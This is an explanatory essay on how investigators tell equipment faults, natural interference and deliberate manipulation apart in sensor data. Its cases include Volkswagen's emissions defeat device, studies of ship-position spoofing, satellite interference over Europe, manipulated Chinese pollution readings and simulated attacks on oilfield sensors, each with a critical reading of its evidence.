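On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Volkswagen a notice of violation. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the EPA announced it jointly in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, which covers four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, puts the number of cars at nearly half a million. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls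 fully on only during them.

The laboratory instruments correctly measured clean exhaust during the test, but the conclusion that it would be equally clean on the road was false. The standard test followed a fixed, published driving pattern, so programmers could write software to recognise it. A watermark that repeated the same coin tosses every day would have the same weakness.

CARB responded by making its tests less predictable. In September 2015, it told manufacturers that it would use additional procedures for diesel cars. In a letter to Volkswagen that November, CARB (2015) reported that it had screened an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg using a new approach alongside the standard test cycles. Both had larger engines than the cars in the original notice.

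The changed tests showed that the technical explanation was inadequate, but because they measured exhaust gases, they could not show whether the cause was deliberate. CARB's letter records that Volkswagen admitted to the regulators on 3 September 2015 that it had installed a defeat device. That settled the question, but investigators of a suspicious sensor reading can seldom count on such an admission.

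## Patterns across many events

When investigators can't expect an admission like Volkswagen's, they can often compare the alarm with others of the same kind. Suppose a tracking screen shows a tanker jumping 40 kilometres inland. The cause could be a broken receiver, a transmitter on the coast, or the tanker's own crew. If the tanker has jumped like this for a year in every sea it crossed, its receiver is probably broken. If 19 other ships in the same bay jumped in the same minute, something outside the ships is affecting them all. If the tanker jumps only when it loads oil under embargo, the crew is the most likely cause.

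| Cause | Who reports falsely | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty device | One device | Wherever it goes | Whenever the fault recurs |
| Software error | Every device with that software | Anywhere | Until an update |
| Weather | Every exposed device | One region | By season, hour or storm |
| Attack from outside | Every device within reach | Around the transmitter | When the attacker works |
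| Attack by the owner | The owner's device | Where the owner has something to hide | When it pays |

Separate faults quickly become a less likely explanation as more ships glitch in the same hour. As an invented example, suppose 20 ships lie in the bay, and each independently has a glitch in one hour out of 2,000. An analyst will see a glitch about every four days, two ships with glitches in the same hour about every two and a half years, and three about every 800 years. A shared fault could still explain such a coincidence. A failing radio station on shore could garble the messages of all 20 ships at once, just as fog can make two detectors err together.

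### Ships that jump together

In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) looked for such coincidences worldwide, using AIS data collected from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The first of their two stages examined each ship separately.

1. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, predicts the ship's next position on the assumption that it holds its speed and course. The filter starts afresh after any gap of more than seven minutes.
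2. The method marks a reported position as anomalous if it lies more than 5 km from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or is on land.
3. An episode begins when at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window are anomalous. It ends after 120 minutes without an anomaly.

The thresholds are deliberately set high to allow for natural error. Large container ships are designed for about 19 to 25 knots, and even fast patrol boats reach only 35 to 45. Echoes and timing errors can shift a position by hundreds of metres, but not normally by 5 km.

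The second stage compares ships. For each episode, the method draws a line from the last normal position before it to the first normal position after it. Where lines from several ships cross, the ships may have shared a cause. The method groups crossings that lie close together, using a radius of 50 km and a minimum of five points. Raymaker and colleagues based the radius on how far a transmitter on the ground can reach before the curve of the Earth blocks its signal:

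$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_t}+\sqrt{h_r}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance in kilometres, and $h_t$ and $h_r$ are the heights in metres of the transmitter and the ship's antenna. Plausible heights give distances of 26 to 64 km. A transmitter on an aircraft could reach further, and the method might then split the affected area into several groups.

The first stage found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, with a median length of 40 minutes. The second stage reduced these to 31 hotspots. Raymaker and colleagues consider the evidence for spoofing strong in at least 22 of them. Outside reports or known conflicts support the finding in 13 of those 22, while the other nine have a distinctive shape or timing but no outside support. The evidence for the remaining nine of the 31 hotspots is only suggestive.

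The shapes of the false tracks are some of the best evidence of spoofing. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles, sometimes for days. Off Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to jump to the same small area beside an airport in Jordan. Near Port Sudan in the Red Sea, ships appeared to jump onto straight lines tens of kilometres long. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground there in May 2025 after its reported track jumped onto such a line. The lines from January 2025 lie on the same latitude to the fifth decimal place of a degree, about one metre. Separate receiver faults on different ships, five months apart, would be unlikely to match that closely.

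The ships off Gaza were probably not the target. A sailor whose screen places the ship at an airport knows at once that the position is wrong, and Raymaker and colleagues suggest that the signals came from air defences. The ships' false positions still count as spoofing because somebody produced the false signals deliberately, even if nobody meant to deceive the ships.

### Checks in place of ground truth

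Nobody recorded where all these ships really were. When the conference reviewers complained that the study gives no rates of false positives or missed detections, Raymaker and colleagues replied that nobody has the data to measure those rates. The researchers relied on several indirect checks instead.

They first followed a position report from the satellite to the database and asked what could go wrong at each step. Magnetic storms and echoes cause errors far smaller than 5 km. Jamming would leave gaps instead of false tracks. A defective receiver or transmitter affects one ship, so the second stage removes those errors. This reasoning is sound for these causes, but it leaves out a fault in the network that collects the messages, which could affect many ships together.

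Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern in Danish government data near Copenhagen and in American government data in the Gulf of Mexico, which makes such a fault less likely in those two places. The other 29 hotspots depend on one commercial feed, because the public feeds do not cover them well enough.

In the Gulf of Mexico event on 31 December, almost 200 ships appeared to jump thousands of kilometres north–south or east–west at the same time. A magnetic storm struck that day, but at a different hour, and its effects would have been far too small to explain the jumps. Raymaker and colleagues favour spoofing, possibly from a military test. But an error that corrupts only latitude or only longitude would also produce jumps in those directions, and they have no recording of the radio signals to determine the cause. The size of the event is also uncertain, because only 13 ships met the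 70% rule, while 1,196 had at least one anomalous position.

Raymaker and colleagues looked for natural errors by running the first stage on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. It flagged 89 of about 90,600 ships, or 0.1%. They traced most of the false positives they examined to shared identity numbers and faulty transmitters. If the same rate held worldwide, about 360 of the 2,663 flagged ships would be natural errors, which is why the comparison between ships matters. Hong Kong is a slightly awkward choice for one of the 22 ports, because one of the 13 hotspots with outside support is "near Hong Kong".

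They also checked whether crews could have agreed to falsify their positions. The median hotspot included ships under 30 flags and of five types, and 72% of its ships followed the same pattern. That many unrelated crews are unlikely to have coordinated a deception. The argument is weaker for one hotspot on China's inland rivers, where the ships are all from a single country.

Changing the thresholds made little difference in most cases. All 31 hotspots remained when the distance limit varied from 2 to 10 km, but only 17 remained when 90% of positions had to be anomalous. These tests show that the hotspots don't depend on one particular setting. They don't show that spoofing was the cause, because hotspots caused by a persistent fault in the data would also remain.

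Matches with known events are the closest thing to ground truth, but their quality varies. The match in the Red Sea, which agrees to within a metre, is very specific. Off Gaza, the researchers compare peaks in spoofing with nine events in a little over two months, including failed ceasefire talks, but report no statistical test. With so many events, some overlap would be likely by chance. They also count a hotspot in the Gulf of Thailand as having outside support because spoofing has been documented in China. They put a hotspot off Norway in the "strong evidence" group, although its tracks are irregular and it appeared only once, briefly. The total of 22 is therefore best read as an expert judgement, not a count of proven cases.

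The method misses false tracks that stay within 5 km of the prediction or last less than half an hour, so Raymaker and colleagues call their results a lower bound on spoofing. That is right if the 22 hotspots are all spoofing, but some may not be, because the strict thresholds reduce false alarms without eliminating them.

### Ships that falsify their own position

The comparison between ships can detect a transmitter that affects a whole area, but it excludes any case that involves only one ship. This includes what Raymaker and colleagues call *self-spoofing*, in which a crew falsifies its own ship's position.

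Their program first puts all isolated cases into one class, "self-spoofed or faulty". If an identity number stays the same while the name, call sign or flag changes, the program treats the number as probably shared by several ships. If the identity is stable but the ship has unusually many anomalies, the program labels the transmitter faulty. It would do the same for a ship whose crew falsified its position every week under its own name, so these rules cannot distinguish repeated spoofing from a broken transmitter.

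The researchers then checked the ships against sanctions lists to look for a motive. The tanker *Hyperion* carried Russian oil, and the United States, the EU, Britain and others imposed sanctions on it between January and July 2025. On its voyages to China, it reported false positions inland near Vladivostok. Other ships on the route at the same time did not have this problem, so a regional transmitter probably wasn't the cause. The false positions appeared only near ports, which a random fault would not normally explain.

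A crew with something to hide may broadcast false positions rather than switch off its transmitter, because insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign. False positions leave no gap in the record, and they can fool a regulator who follows the ship by satellite, though not someone who can see it from the harbour.

The total number of self-spoofers is much less certain than this one case. Raymaker and colleagues identify between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships as likely self-spoofers, depending on how strictly they count. Some of these ships may be victims, because other ships sometimes use a sanctioned ship's identity number. Raymaker and colleagues also do not report how often comparable ships without sanctions show the same anomalies. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how much being on the sanctions list should raise the probability of deception.

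A crew could also exploit the grouping rule by falsifying its ship's position inside the Black Sea hotspot while other ships' reported positions were jumping. The program would probably count that ship among the victims.

### Messages that imitate interference

A check for impossible speeds can miss several kinds of innocent error. In *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (RFI stands for radio-frequency interference), Park, Cho and Son (2026) tried to remove these errors before grouping the ships. They analysed about 966 million AIS messages from 37,460 ships in Korean coastal waters in November and December 2024.

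Two of the errors arise in the messages rather than in the ships' navigation. In one, two ships share an identity number, so they look like a single ship leaping back and forth. In the other, the network resends an old message with a new timestamp. In one example, a ship moving at 7.1 metres per second appeared twice at the same position, 57 seconds apart. It had moved about 400 metres in between, so its track seemed to jump backwards.

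To find duplicated numbers, the program looks for the same number in two distant places at once. It discards the messages if this happens with only one number in the area, but keeps them if it happens with several, because a spoofer could affect several ships together. To find old messages, it looks for exact repeats of position, speed and course from a ship that reports it is moving. It keeps repeats from a stationary ship, which can correctly send the same position twice.

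The program then predicts each ship's movement and divides any unexpected jump in position by the time since the last report. It flags results of 30 metres per second or more. It then groups anomalies that lie within 10 km and 30 minutes of each other, and accepts a group as a regional event only if it affects several ships and at least 60% of those in the area. The table shows what happened to the movement anomalies.

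| Classification | Position reports | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| Removed first: duplicated identity number | 976,820 | 144 |
| Removed first: old message sent again | 2,442,344 | 12,709 |
| Anomalous movement after these removals | 1,008,266 | 5,242 |
| Of these: lasting fault on one ship | 870,261 | 76 |
| Of these: passing fault on one ship | 115,513 | 2,157 |
| Of these: regional event resembling spoofing | 424 | 134 |

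The 424 reports form 48 events, which make up about 0.04% of the remaining anomalies. 76 ships account for 86% of those anomalies. One ship reported false positions in one separate area on each of the 47 days it sent messages, while nearby ships had no trouble. Another ship's track shifted sideways on a single day, and an analyst who saw only that track might well have suspected spoofing.

These proportions depend partly on the classification rules. Park, Cho and Son classify every anomaly confined to one ship as a fault, so their method would also label a tanker spoofing its own position as faulty. They acknowledge that AIS data alone isn't enough to distinguish a duplicated number from a spoofed position when only one ship is involved.

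Even the 48 regional events are weaker evidence than those in the global study. In the main example, the reported positions of two ships repeatedly jumped about 200 metres within a second during one afternoon, while their reported speed and course barely changed. A third ship nearby was unaffected. Raymaker and colleagues would have ignored jumps of that size because natural errors can cause them. Park, Cho and Son call the events "spoofing-consistent" and do not claim proof.

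Park, Cho and Son also looked for jamming and found 98 groups of ships whose messages stopped at the same time. In one case, the network received nothing for 977 seconds from five ships within about 10 km, but it still received messages from 356 other ships within 150 km, so the network as a whole was working. South Korea's military had announced GPS jamming in the region in early November, but the researchers could not match individual events to the military's reports.

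### Brief interference from space

Interference can affect a much larger area than a ground transmitter could reach. *Chasing Lightning* (Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys, 2026) investigates brief drops in the quality of satellite navigation signals across Europe, Greenland and Canada. The interference only weakened reception, so it resembles jamming, not spoofing. The case is still relevant here because the researchers identified the source but could not tell whether the interference was deliberate.

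They used 165 fixed receivers that report signal quality every second. For a satellite whose signal quality at second $k$ is $z_k$, in decibels, they measured the depth of a sudden drop as

$$\xi_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{k-3}+z_{k+3}\right)-z_k$$

The formula compares the current value with the average of the values three seconds earlier and three seconds later. If the quality falls from 45 to 39 and then recovers, $\xi_k$ is 6. If it declines steadily as the satellite moves towards the horizon, $\xi_k$ is about zero. Each station averages $\xi_k$ over all the satellites it receives.

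Clements and colleagues set each station's alarm so that natural noise would trigger it on average once in 10,000 readings. With a reading every second, a station would raise about nine false alarms a day, so an alarm from one station means little. But on 9 June 2021, 58 stations raised an alarm at the same time, including stations in Finland, Italy and Greenland. The drop lasted about three seconds. No transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft could have reached all of them, so the source had to be in space.

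Between January 2019 and early May 2026, Clements and colleagues found 75 days with strong events, in which at least one station lost 5 decibels or more. They found another 47 days with weaker events. The first strong event was in October 2019. The worst drop, at a station in Poland in 2025, was 10 decibels.

The sun can also disturb navigation signals over a large area, so the researchers compared these events with a solar radio burst on 11 November 2025.

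| | Brief events since 2019 | Solar radio burst |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually 3 to 5 seconds | Hundreds of seconds |
| Area | Europe, Greenland and Canada | Sunlit side of the Earth |
| Frequencies | Narrow bands around the main GPS frequency | All GPS frequencies |
| Largest drop | 10 decibels | As much as 17 decibels |

Most of the strong events also occurred during business hours on working days, measured in Universal Time. Eight-hour working days from Monday to Friday take up only 24% of a week, so events at random times would mostly fall outside them. Clements and colleagues conclude that the concentration in working hours suggests human involvement. Activity in the sun and the atmosphere may vary with the time of day, but it does not follow the working week. Within a day, strong bursts often came at multiples of 150 seconds.

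### Identifying the satellite

Signal quality measurements alone left too many candidate satellites. For the June 2021 event, 201 catalogued satellites were above the horizon at every station that raised an alarm. On 11 February 2026, receivers in Amsterdam and Trondheim recorded the interfering signal itself for the same 2.3 seconds, which gave a better chance of identifying the source.

Clements and colleagues measured the difference between the signal's arrival times in Amsterdam and Trondheim. Suppose a satellite is 30,000 km from Amsterdam and 29,700 km from Trondheim. Radio waves travel 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal reaches Trondheim one millisecond earlier. Many positions in space would give the same delay, but the delay changes as the satellite moves. The researchers took 40 measurements over two seconds and compared them with the delays predicted for each satellite in a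 public catalogue.

Cosmos 2546, one of six satellites in a Russian missile early-warning system, was the only satellite above the horizon that fitted the data. Once the researchers allowed for a small error in its catalogued orbit, the measurements differed from the prediction by only about a metre. No other satellite fitted until the assumed orbital errors reached 500 km. The researchers had also tested the method on GPS satellites, whose positions they knew, and the measured delays agreed with the predictions to within 15 nanoseconds, equivalent to less than 5 metres.

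The evidence against the whole system is less direct. Russia launched Cosmos 2546 in May 2020, so that satellite did not cause the events of 2019, and it was not over Europe during some later ones. But on all 75 days, at least one satellite of the system was well above the horizon for every affected station. Clements and colleagues consider it highly probable that the satellites are collectively responsible. However, an early-warning system needs satellites high over the northern hemisphere most of the time, so at least one might also have been well above the horizon for all those stations on many days without interference, and the paper does not report how often this happened.

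None of this establishes intent. The working hours suggest human activity and the delays identify a satellite, but an operator testing a transmitter every weekday for some other purpose would leave the same evidence. Clements and colleagues leave the question open, writing that the interference would signal a serious escalation "if deliberate". They also describe two earlier cases in which investigators could trace interference with navigation signals to navigation satellites, though faulty or badly configured hardware had apparently caused it by accident.

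### Readings that stop just below a threshold

Someone who changes data to serve their own interests may leave a pattern that investigators can look for without knowing how the data were changed. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for such a pattern in the air pollution figures that Chinese cities reported about themselves from 2001 to 2010. The suspected manipulation would hide real pollution rather than raise a false alarm, but the same reasoning applies whenever someone benefits from a reading falling on one side of a threshold.

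The central government counted a day as a "blue-sky day" if the air pollution index stayed within a limit of 100. Air quality made up a fifth of a city's environmental grade. Between 2006 and 2010, a city with automatic monitoring and a share $p$ of blue-sky days received

$$20 \times \frac{p-30\%}{55\%}$$

points, with a maximum of 20 at 85% and none below 30%. One more blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. Officials' chances of promotion depended partly on such results, so they had a reason to lower a reading that was slightly too high and little reason to change one that was far above the limit.

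Ghanem and Zhang used a discontinuity test that the economist Justin McCrary had published in 2008. It compares how common readings are just above and just below the limit. Suppose honest readings would put 30, 28 and 26 days in the three narrow bands below it and 24, 22 and 20 days in the three bands above. If officials move ten readings from the band just above to the band just below, the counts become 30, 28 and 36 below, then 14, 22 and 20 above. The sudden fall from 36 to 14 is about three times what chance variation would normally produce. The real test fits a smooth curve to each side of the limit and measures the gap as

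$$\theta = \ln f^{+} - \ln f^{-}$$

where $f^{+}$ and $f^{-}$ are the heights of the two curves at the limit. Honest readings should give a value near zero. A sensor that drifts or sticks should not produce a gap exactly at the limit either, because nothing in the instrument depends on the government's rules.

About half of the 113 cities had such a gap in their figures for PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across). The figures for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide showed no comparable evidence. This fits manipulation well, since PM10 was usually the pollutant that kept a city from recording a blue-sky day. Suspicious readings were also more likely when visibility was high and the wind was weak. On such days pollution does not blow away, but the sky looks clear enough for a false figure to be believable.

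Readings can collect below a limit for innocent reasons. A city can actually clean the air by banning cars or closing factories for a few days. Ghanem and Zhang argue that such measures can produce more readings below the limit but should not produce a sharp gap, because nobody can control pollution precisely enough to keep it just under the limit. The argument would fail if a city could watch its readings during the day and stop traffic at exactly the right moment.

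The index can also create a gap. If it rises by one point for every unit of pollution below the limit but one point for every two units above it, each point above the limit covers twice as wide a range of pollution. The number of days per point then jumps at the limit even if nobody has altered the data. Ghanem and Zhang avoided this problem by obtaining confidential data on the pollutant concentrations. They still describe their results as "suggestive evidence" because the test depends on assumptions about how unmanipulated data would look.

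The test flags a city's record without identifying which days are false. A later method estimates how many days are false. Using it, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) calculated in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* that 4% to 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year resulted from manipulation. That would be 10 to 42 days in a year with 250 reported blue-sky days.

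Officials who knew about the test could defeat it by lowering every reading by a tenth. The distribution would shift but stay smooth, and only an independent measurement would reveal the change. US embassies and consulates in China run their own monitors, and *Local Monitoring Stations Under Report Air Pollution in China*, a trade-press article, describes a study that found significant differences between their readings and those of local stations in five cities. Monitors that no one has tampered with can also disagree if they are in different parts of a city, so a difference does not prove manipulation. In 2012, the environment ministry announced a system that sends readings automatically and in real time to the central government and the public. According to *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China*, this made it much harder for local governments to manipulate the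 data. Someone who still wanted a false reading would then have to make the instrument itself produce it.

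## Combining the evidence and acting on an uncertain cause

A reading usually travels over a network to a program that acts on it, and the equipment, the network and the program may each keep a record. If an attacker changes the reading on the way, the records will disagree unless the attacker can alter all of them. Investigators can therefore compare the records for evidence about the cause.

### Matching logs with measurements

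*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for comparing such records, designed for distributed energy resources. These are small power sources, such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries, that a utility coordinates with management software. Industry analysts already compare physical measurements with computer records by hand, and the procedure automates part of this slow work.

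The procedure uses three copies of each measurement: one recorded in the field, one in the captured network packet, and one in the management software's log. It also needs a record of past values from normal operation.

1. An analyst learns from the incident report which measurement looked wrong and finds the program variables that hold it.
2. An algorithm traces the data backwards from those variables to where they entered the program, and forwards to the command that the program sent to the equipment. This is a form of *taint analysis*, which security researchers use to follow untrusted data through a program.
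3. The algorithm removes unimportant steps from the resulting graph. In one example this reduced the graph from 57 points to 41. The analyst then selects the paths that fit the events recorded during the incident.
4. Another algorithm compares the three copies and checks the value against a histogram of normal values. It also checks whether each later variable in the program changed as the earlier ones would lead one to expect.
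5. The analyst decides on the cause.

An unusual value that is the same in all three copies suggests a fault in the equipment. If the packet differs from the field measurement, somebody may have changed the value in transit (*false data injection*). If a variable changes inside the program with no matching change in its inputs, somebody may have overwritten the program's memory (*memory corruption*).

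Ahsan and colleagues tried the procedure on five cases. The values in the table are rounded magnitudes measured at the equipment.

| True cause | Field measurement | Packet and software log | Variables in the program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | 1,972,302 | 1,972,302 | As expected | Fault |
| False data injection | 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | As expected | False data injection |
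| Memory corruption affecting reactive power | Normal | Same | Unexpected change | Memory corruption |
| Memory corruption affecting active power | 1,243,590 | 1,243,590 | Unexpected change | Memory corruption |
| Equipment fault, then a slightly altered packet | 1,972,302 | 1,896,739 | As expected | False data injection |

Ahsan and colleagues constructed the last case to show how the procedure can fail. The procedure misses the fault because it recognizes one only when all three copies match. Its verdict is half right, since somebody did inject false data, but an operator who relied on it would secure the network and leave the broken equipment running. The mistake looks avoidable. The field measurement was outside the normal range, so comparing that copy alone with the histogram would have shown that something was already wrong before the data reached the network.

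The four correct verdicts are weak evidence of accuracy because the researchers made up the recorded events, knew the causes and reported no error rates. They hope to build a larger test with an industry partner.

The verdicts also go further than the records justify. Like measurements at both ends of a control loop, the copies show where a value changed but not whether somebody changed it on purpose. A programming error could look like memory corruption. Spoofing the sensor itself leaves three matching copies, which the procedure treats as a sign of a fault.

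Analysts still have to select the relevant paths, decide how large a deviation counts as moderate or high, and draw the conclusion. They also need good records. Noise can distort the histograms, and losing the field measurements or the packets can weaken the conclusion. Gaps in the software log often matter less, because a false value carries over into later variables. Small clock errors should do little harm, since the procedure relies on the order of events.

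Even so, the extra records give investigators evidence about the cause of an alarm, which most detectors lack. According to *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a position paper on industrial control systems, most detectors that learn from plant data cannot distinguish a fault from an attack. *CyPhERS* (2023), an earlier system that combines network and process data, was compared with three such detectors on data from a plant with tanks, pumps and valves. The three detected anomalies, but none could indicate that an attack had caused them. The *CyPhERS* paper also concludes that some of the dataset's labels were wrong, so even recorded causes may not be reliable ground truth.

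### Adding up several clues

Each clue multiplies the odds of an attack by its likelihood ratio, and investigators can multiply the ratios together if the clues are independent under each cause. Suppose that 2% of false alarms are attacks, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that a packet that differs from the field measurement is 20 times as likely in an attack as in a natural error, and that simultaneous false readings from three sensors on one gateway are five times as likely. Together, the two clues multiply the odds by 100 and raise the probability of an attack to 67%.

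However, the clues may not be independent. If a broken gateway typically causes both the altered packet and the three false readings, an investigator who has found the packet learns almost nothing more from the readings. The odds of an attack then rise only by a factor of 20, to a probability of 29%. A classifier can learn such dependencies, but it needs many examples whose causes are known.

### Four causes in a simulated oilfield

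Simulations can supply those examples. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, by Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, simulates four oil wells that feed a common pipe. Fifteen instruments measure pressure, temperature and flow at each well and in the common pipe, and send their readings through three gateways.

Each simulated episode lasts 72 hours, with a reading every ten minutes. The wells' readings also change for ordinary reasons, such as a valve adjustment or a short shutdown, so a change alone does not mean that anything is wrong. The classifier has to choose among four causes.

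| Cause | What happens in the simulation | Typical clue |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ordinary operation and weather | None |
| Fault | One or two sensors drift, stick, jump, misread the scale or become noisy | No link to weather |
| Environment | Heat or dust distorts two to eight sensors | Error follows temperature or dust |
| Attack | Somebody shifts, rescales or replays readings, or changes several so that the flows still add up | Sudden or coordinated change, often on one gateway |

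The system compares the instruments with a *digital twin*, a model of the wells that relates the instruments' readings to one another. The twin checks 12 relations and computes a residual for each. For example, the flows from the wells should add up to the flow in the common pipe. If the wells deliver 20, 30, 25 and 25 units but the second well's meter reads 38, the measured flows add up to 8 more than the flow in the pipe. An attacker can remove that residual by adding 8 to the pipe's reading. But the twin also relates each well's flow to its drop in pressure, and the second meter's reading still violates that relation.

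The software examines data in six-hour windows that start an hour apart. It computes 382 features from the residuals and other clues, such as a noise pattern that repeats during a replay. A classifier turns the features into a probability for each cause. The system raises an alarm if the combined probability of the three abnormal causes exceeds a threshold in two successive windows.

Aljumaily and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of windows labelled "attack", for instance, that really are attacks) with recall $R$ (the share of attack windows that get the label):

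$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four causes, was 0.818 at the main simulated site. The individual scores were 0.97 for normal operation, 0.67 for faults, 0.81 for weather and 0.82 for attacks. These scores leave out windows in which the deviation was too small to stand out from the noise. Including those windows lowered the macro-F1 to 0.723.

Nearly all of the useful information came from the physical relations. A classifier that used only their residuals scored 0.816, while one that used raw readings without a twin scored 0.592. Adding a second twin, trained to predict each sensor from the others, made no measurable difference.

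### Fast detection, slow attribution

The classifier detected attacks much sooner than natural errors but was worse at identifying them at the moment of the alarm.

| Cause | Detected | Median delay before alarm | Correct cause at alarm | Correct cause six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 91% | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Environment | 96% | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

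Part of the reason is that an attack's early signs resemble those of a fault. The data window may matter too, because an alarm 1.7 hours after an attack begins relies on a six-hour window in which more than two thirds of the readings predate the attack. Warner and Fellouris (2022), in *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum*, describe a related problem in statistical methods that identify the cause of a sudden change. Many of these methods implicitly use data from before the change, which can make a wrong identification very likely. Warner and Fellouris propose an algorithm that avoids this.

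Waiting cannot resolve every case. Aljumaily and colleagues drew the sizes of faults and attacks from the same range, and they made a drift or jump in one sensor statistically similar to a gradual or sudden attack on one sensor. This similarity limits how well any classifier can tell them apart. Their classifier labelled about 16% of fault windows as attacks and 14% of attack windows as faults. It recognised every stuck sensor but only about half of the drifts and jumps.

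An attacker who knew the twin's relations did much better than the others. This attacker changed seven sensors together to keep the physical residuals close to zero. The system detected 45% of these attacks, compared with about 8% expected by chance, and attributed only 2% to an attack at the time of the alarm. It probably detected them because the attacker ignored how long wells take to warm up and cool down. A more careful attacker might have avoided these detections too.

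The system also failed when the researchers moved it unchanged to a new simulated site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments. The macro-F1 dropped to 0.15, and the system labelled every alarm an attack. After they refitted the twin with 60 normal episodes from the new site, the score rose to 0.83. Moving to a real oilfield would be harder, because all the simulated sites obey the same equations. The study used no field data, so its percentages may not apply to real wells.

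### Choosing an action

An operator has to respond even when the cause is uncertain. Aljumaily and colleagues assigned an illustrative cost to each combination of cause and response. The responses were "compensate" (correct the readings for the weather), "escalate" (call in the security team), and "review" (ask an analyst).

| Response | Cost if normal | Cost if fault | Cost if weather | Cost if attack |
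|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Maintain | 4 | 1 | 4 | 50 |
| Compensate | 2 | 3 | 1 | 50 |
| Escalate | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Review | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Reviewing an attack has an expected loss of 6, which is 3 for the review itself plus 3 for the 5% chance that the analyst fails to resolve the attack and incurs a loss of 60.

Suppose the classifier gives probabilities of 0.1 for normal operation, 0.6 for a fault, 0.2 for weather and 0.1 for an attack. The expected cost of sending a maintenance crew is

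$$0.1\times4 + 0.6\times1 + 0.2\times4 + 0.1\times50 = 6.8$$

The same calculation gives an expected loss of 13.2 for ignoring the alarm, 7.2 for compensating, 6.8 for escalating and 3.3 for a review. The operator should therefore ask for a review, although a fault is by far the most likely cause. The 10% chance of an attack accounts for 5 of the 6.8 units of expected loss from maintenance.

To see how certain the operator has to be before skipping the review, suppose that only a fault and an attack are possible, and let $a$ be the probability of an attack. The expected costs are

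$$\text{maintain: } 1+49a, \qquad \text{review: } 3+3a, \qquad \text{escalate: } 8-6a$$

Maintenance is the cheapest response if the probability of an attack, $a$, is below about 4%, and escalating to the security team is cheapest if $a$ is above about 56%. In between, asking an analyst is cheapest. If no analyst is available, the operator should call the security team once $a$ exceeds about 13%.

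*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states that a system should pass a case to an expert if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the penalty for asking, a general principle that goes back to work by Chow in 1970. In the example with four causes, the best response without a review has an expected loss of 6.8. With a review, the expected loss is 3.3, of which 0.3 comes from the analyst's mistakes and 3 is the penalty for asking. If the analyst resolved only half of the attacks, that total would rise to 6.0, and the review would still be the best choice.

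Aljumaily and colleagues compared several policies over 500 test episodes. The table gives the average cost per episode for two mixtures of causes. The first weights all four causes equally. The second is 88% normal episodes, 5% faults, 5% weather effects and 2% attacks.

| Policy | Equal mixture | Attacks in 2% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest cause | 8.80 | 1.34 |
| Escalate every alarm | 4.28 | 1.59 |
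| Minimize expected cost, without review | 3.74 | 0.95 |
| Minimize expected cost, with review | 3.18 | 0.81 |
| Same, but decide six hours after the alarm | 2.56 | 0.74 |

When attacks and natural errors are equally common, acting on the most likely cause leads to about twice the loss of escalating every alarm, because it treats 58% of attacks as natural errors. When attacks are rare, it leads to slightly less loss than escalating every alarm. Both policies do worse than weighing the possible losses from each action.

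The researchers repeated the comparison with 144 combinations of costs and attack rates. They write in their abstract that a policy of deferring ambiguous cases had the lowest cost in every combination, but in their detailed results the policy without review had the lowest cost in ten. The advantage was sometimes small. When an unnecessary call to the security team cost only 2 units, escalating every alarm cost 0.65 per episode, compared with 0.61 for the best policy.

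These results depend on having enough analysts. The policy that allows a review at the time of the alarm sent 55% of abnormal episodes for review. If a sandstorm or an attacker set off hundreds of alarms at once, the analysts would fall behind, and the fixed penalty of 3 units per review would no longer hold.

### When waiting is worth its price

The cost table omits any further damage an attacker could do during the six hours of waiting. Aljumaily and colleagues calculate that waiting is worthwhile only if an attack in progress does less than about 0.23 to 0.50 units of damage per hour. If a missed attack costs $600,000, that is about $2,300 to $5,000 an hour. Many attacks on an oilfield could presumably do more damage than this.

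The benefit of waiting depends on the evidence it will bring. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a fault and a 20% chance of an attack. An immediate review has an expected cost of 3.6. Suppose also that within six hours a clue will appear in 90% of attacks and 10% of faults. The operator could then escalate if the clue appears and send a maintenance crew if it does not, with an expected cost of

$$0.18\times2 + 0.08\times8 + 0.02\times50 + 0.72\times1 = 2.72$$

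The four terms cover an attack with the clue, a fault with the clue, an attack without it and a fault without it. Waiting reduces the expected loss by 0.88 units, before counting any further damage. With a 20% chance that an attack is in progress, waiting six hours adds 1.2 times the hourly damage to the expected loss. Waiting is better if an attack does less than about 0.73 units of damage per hour.

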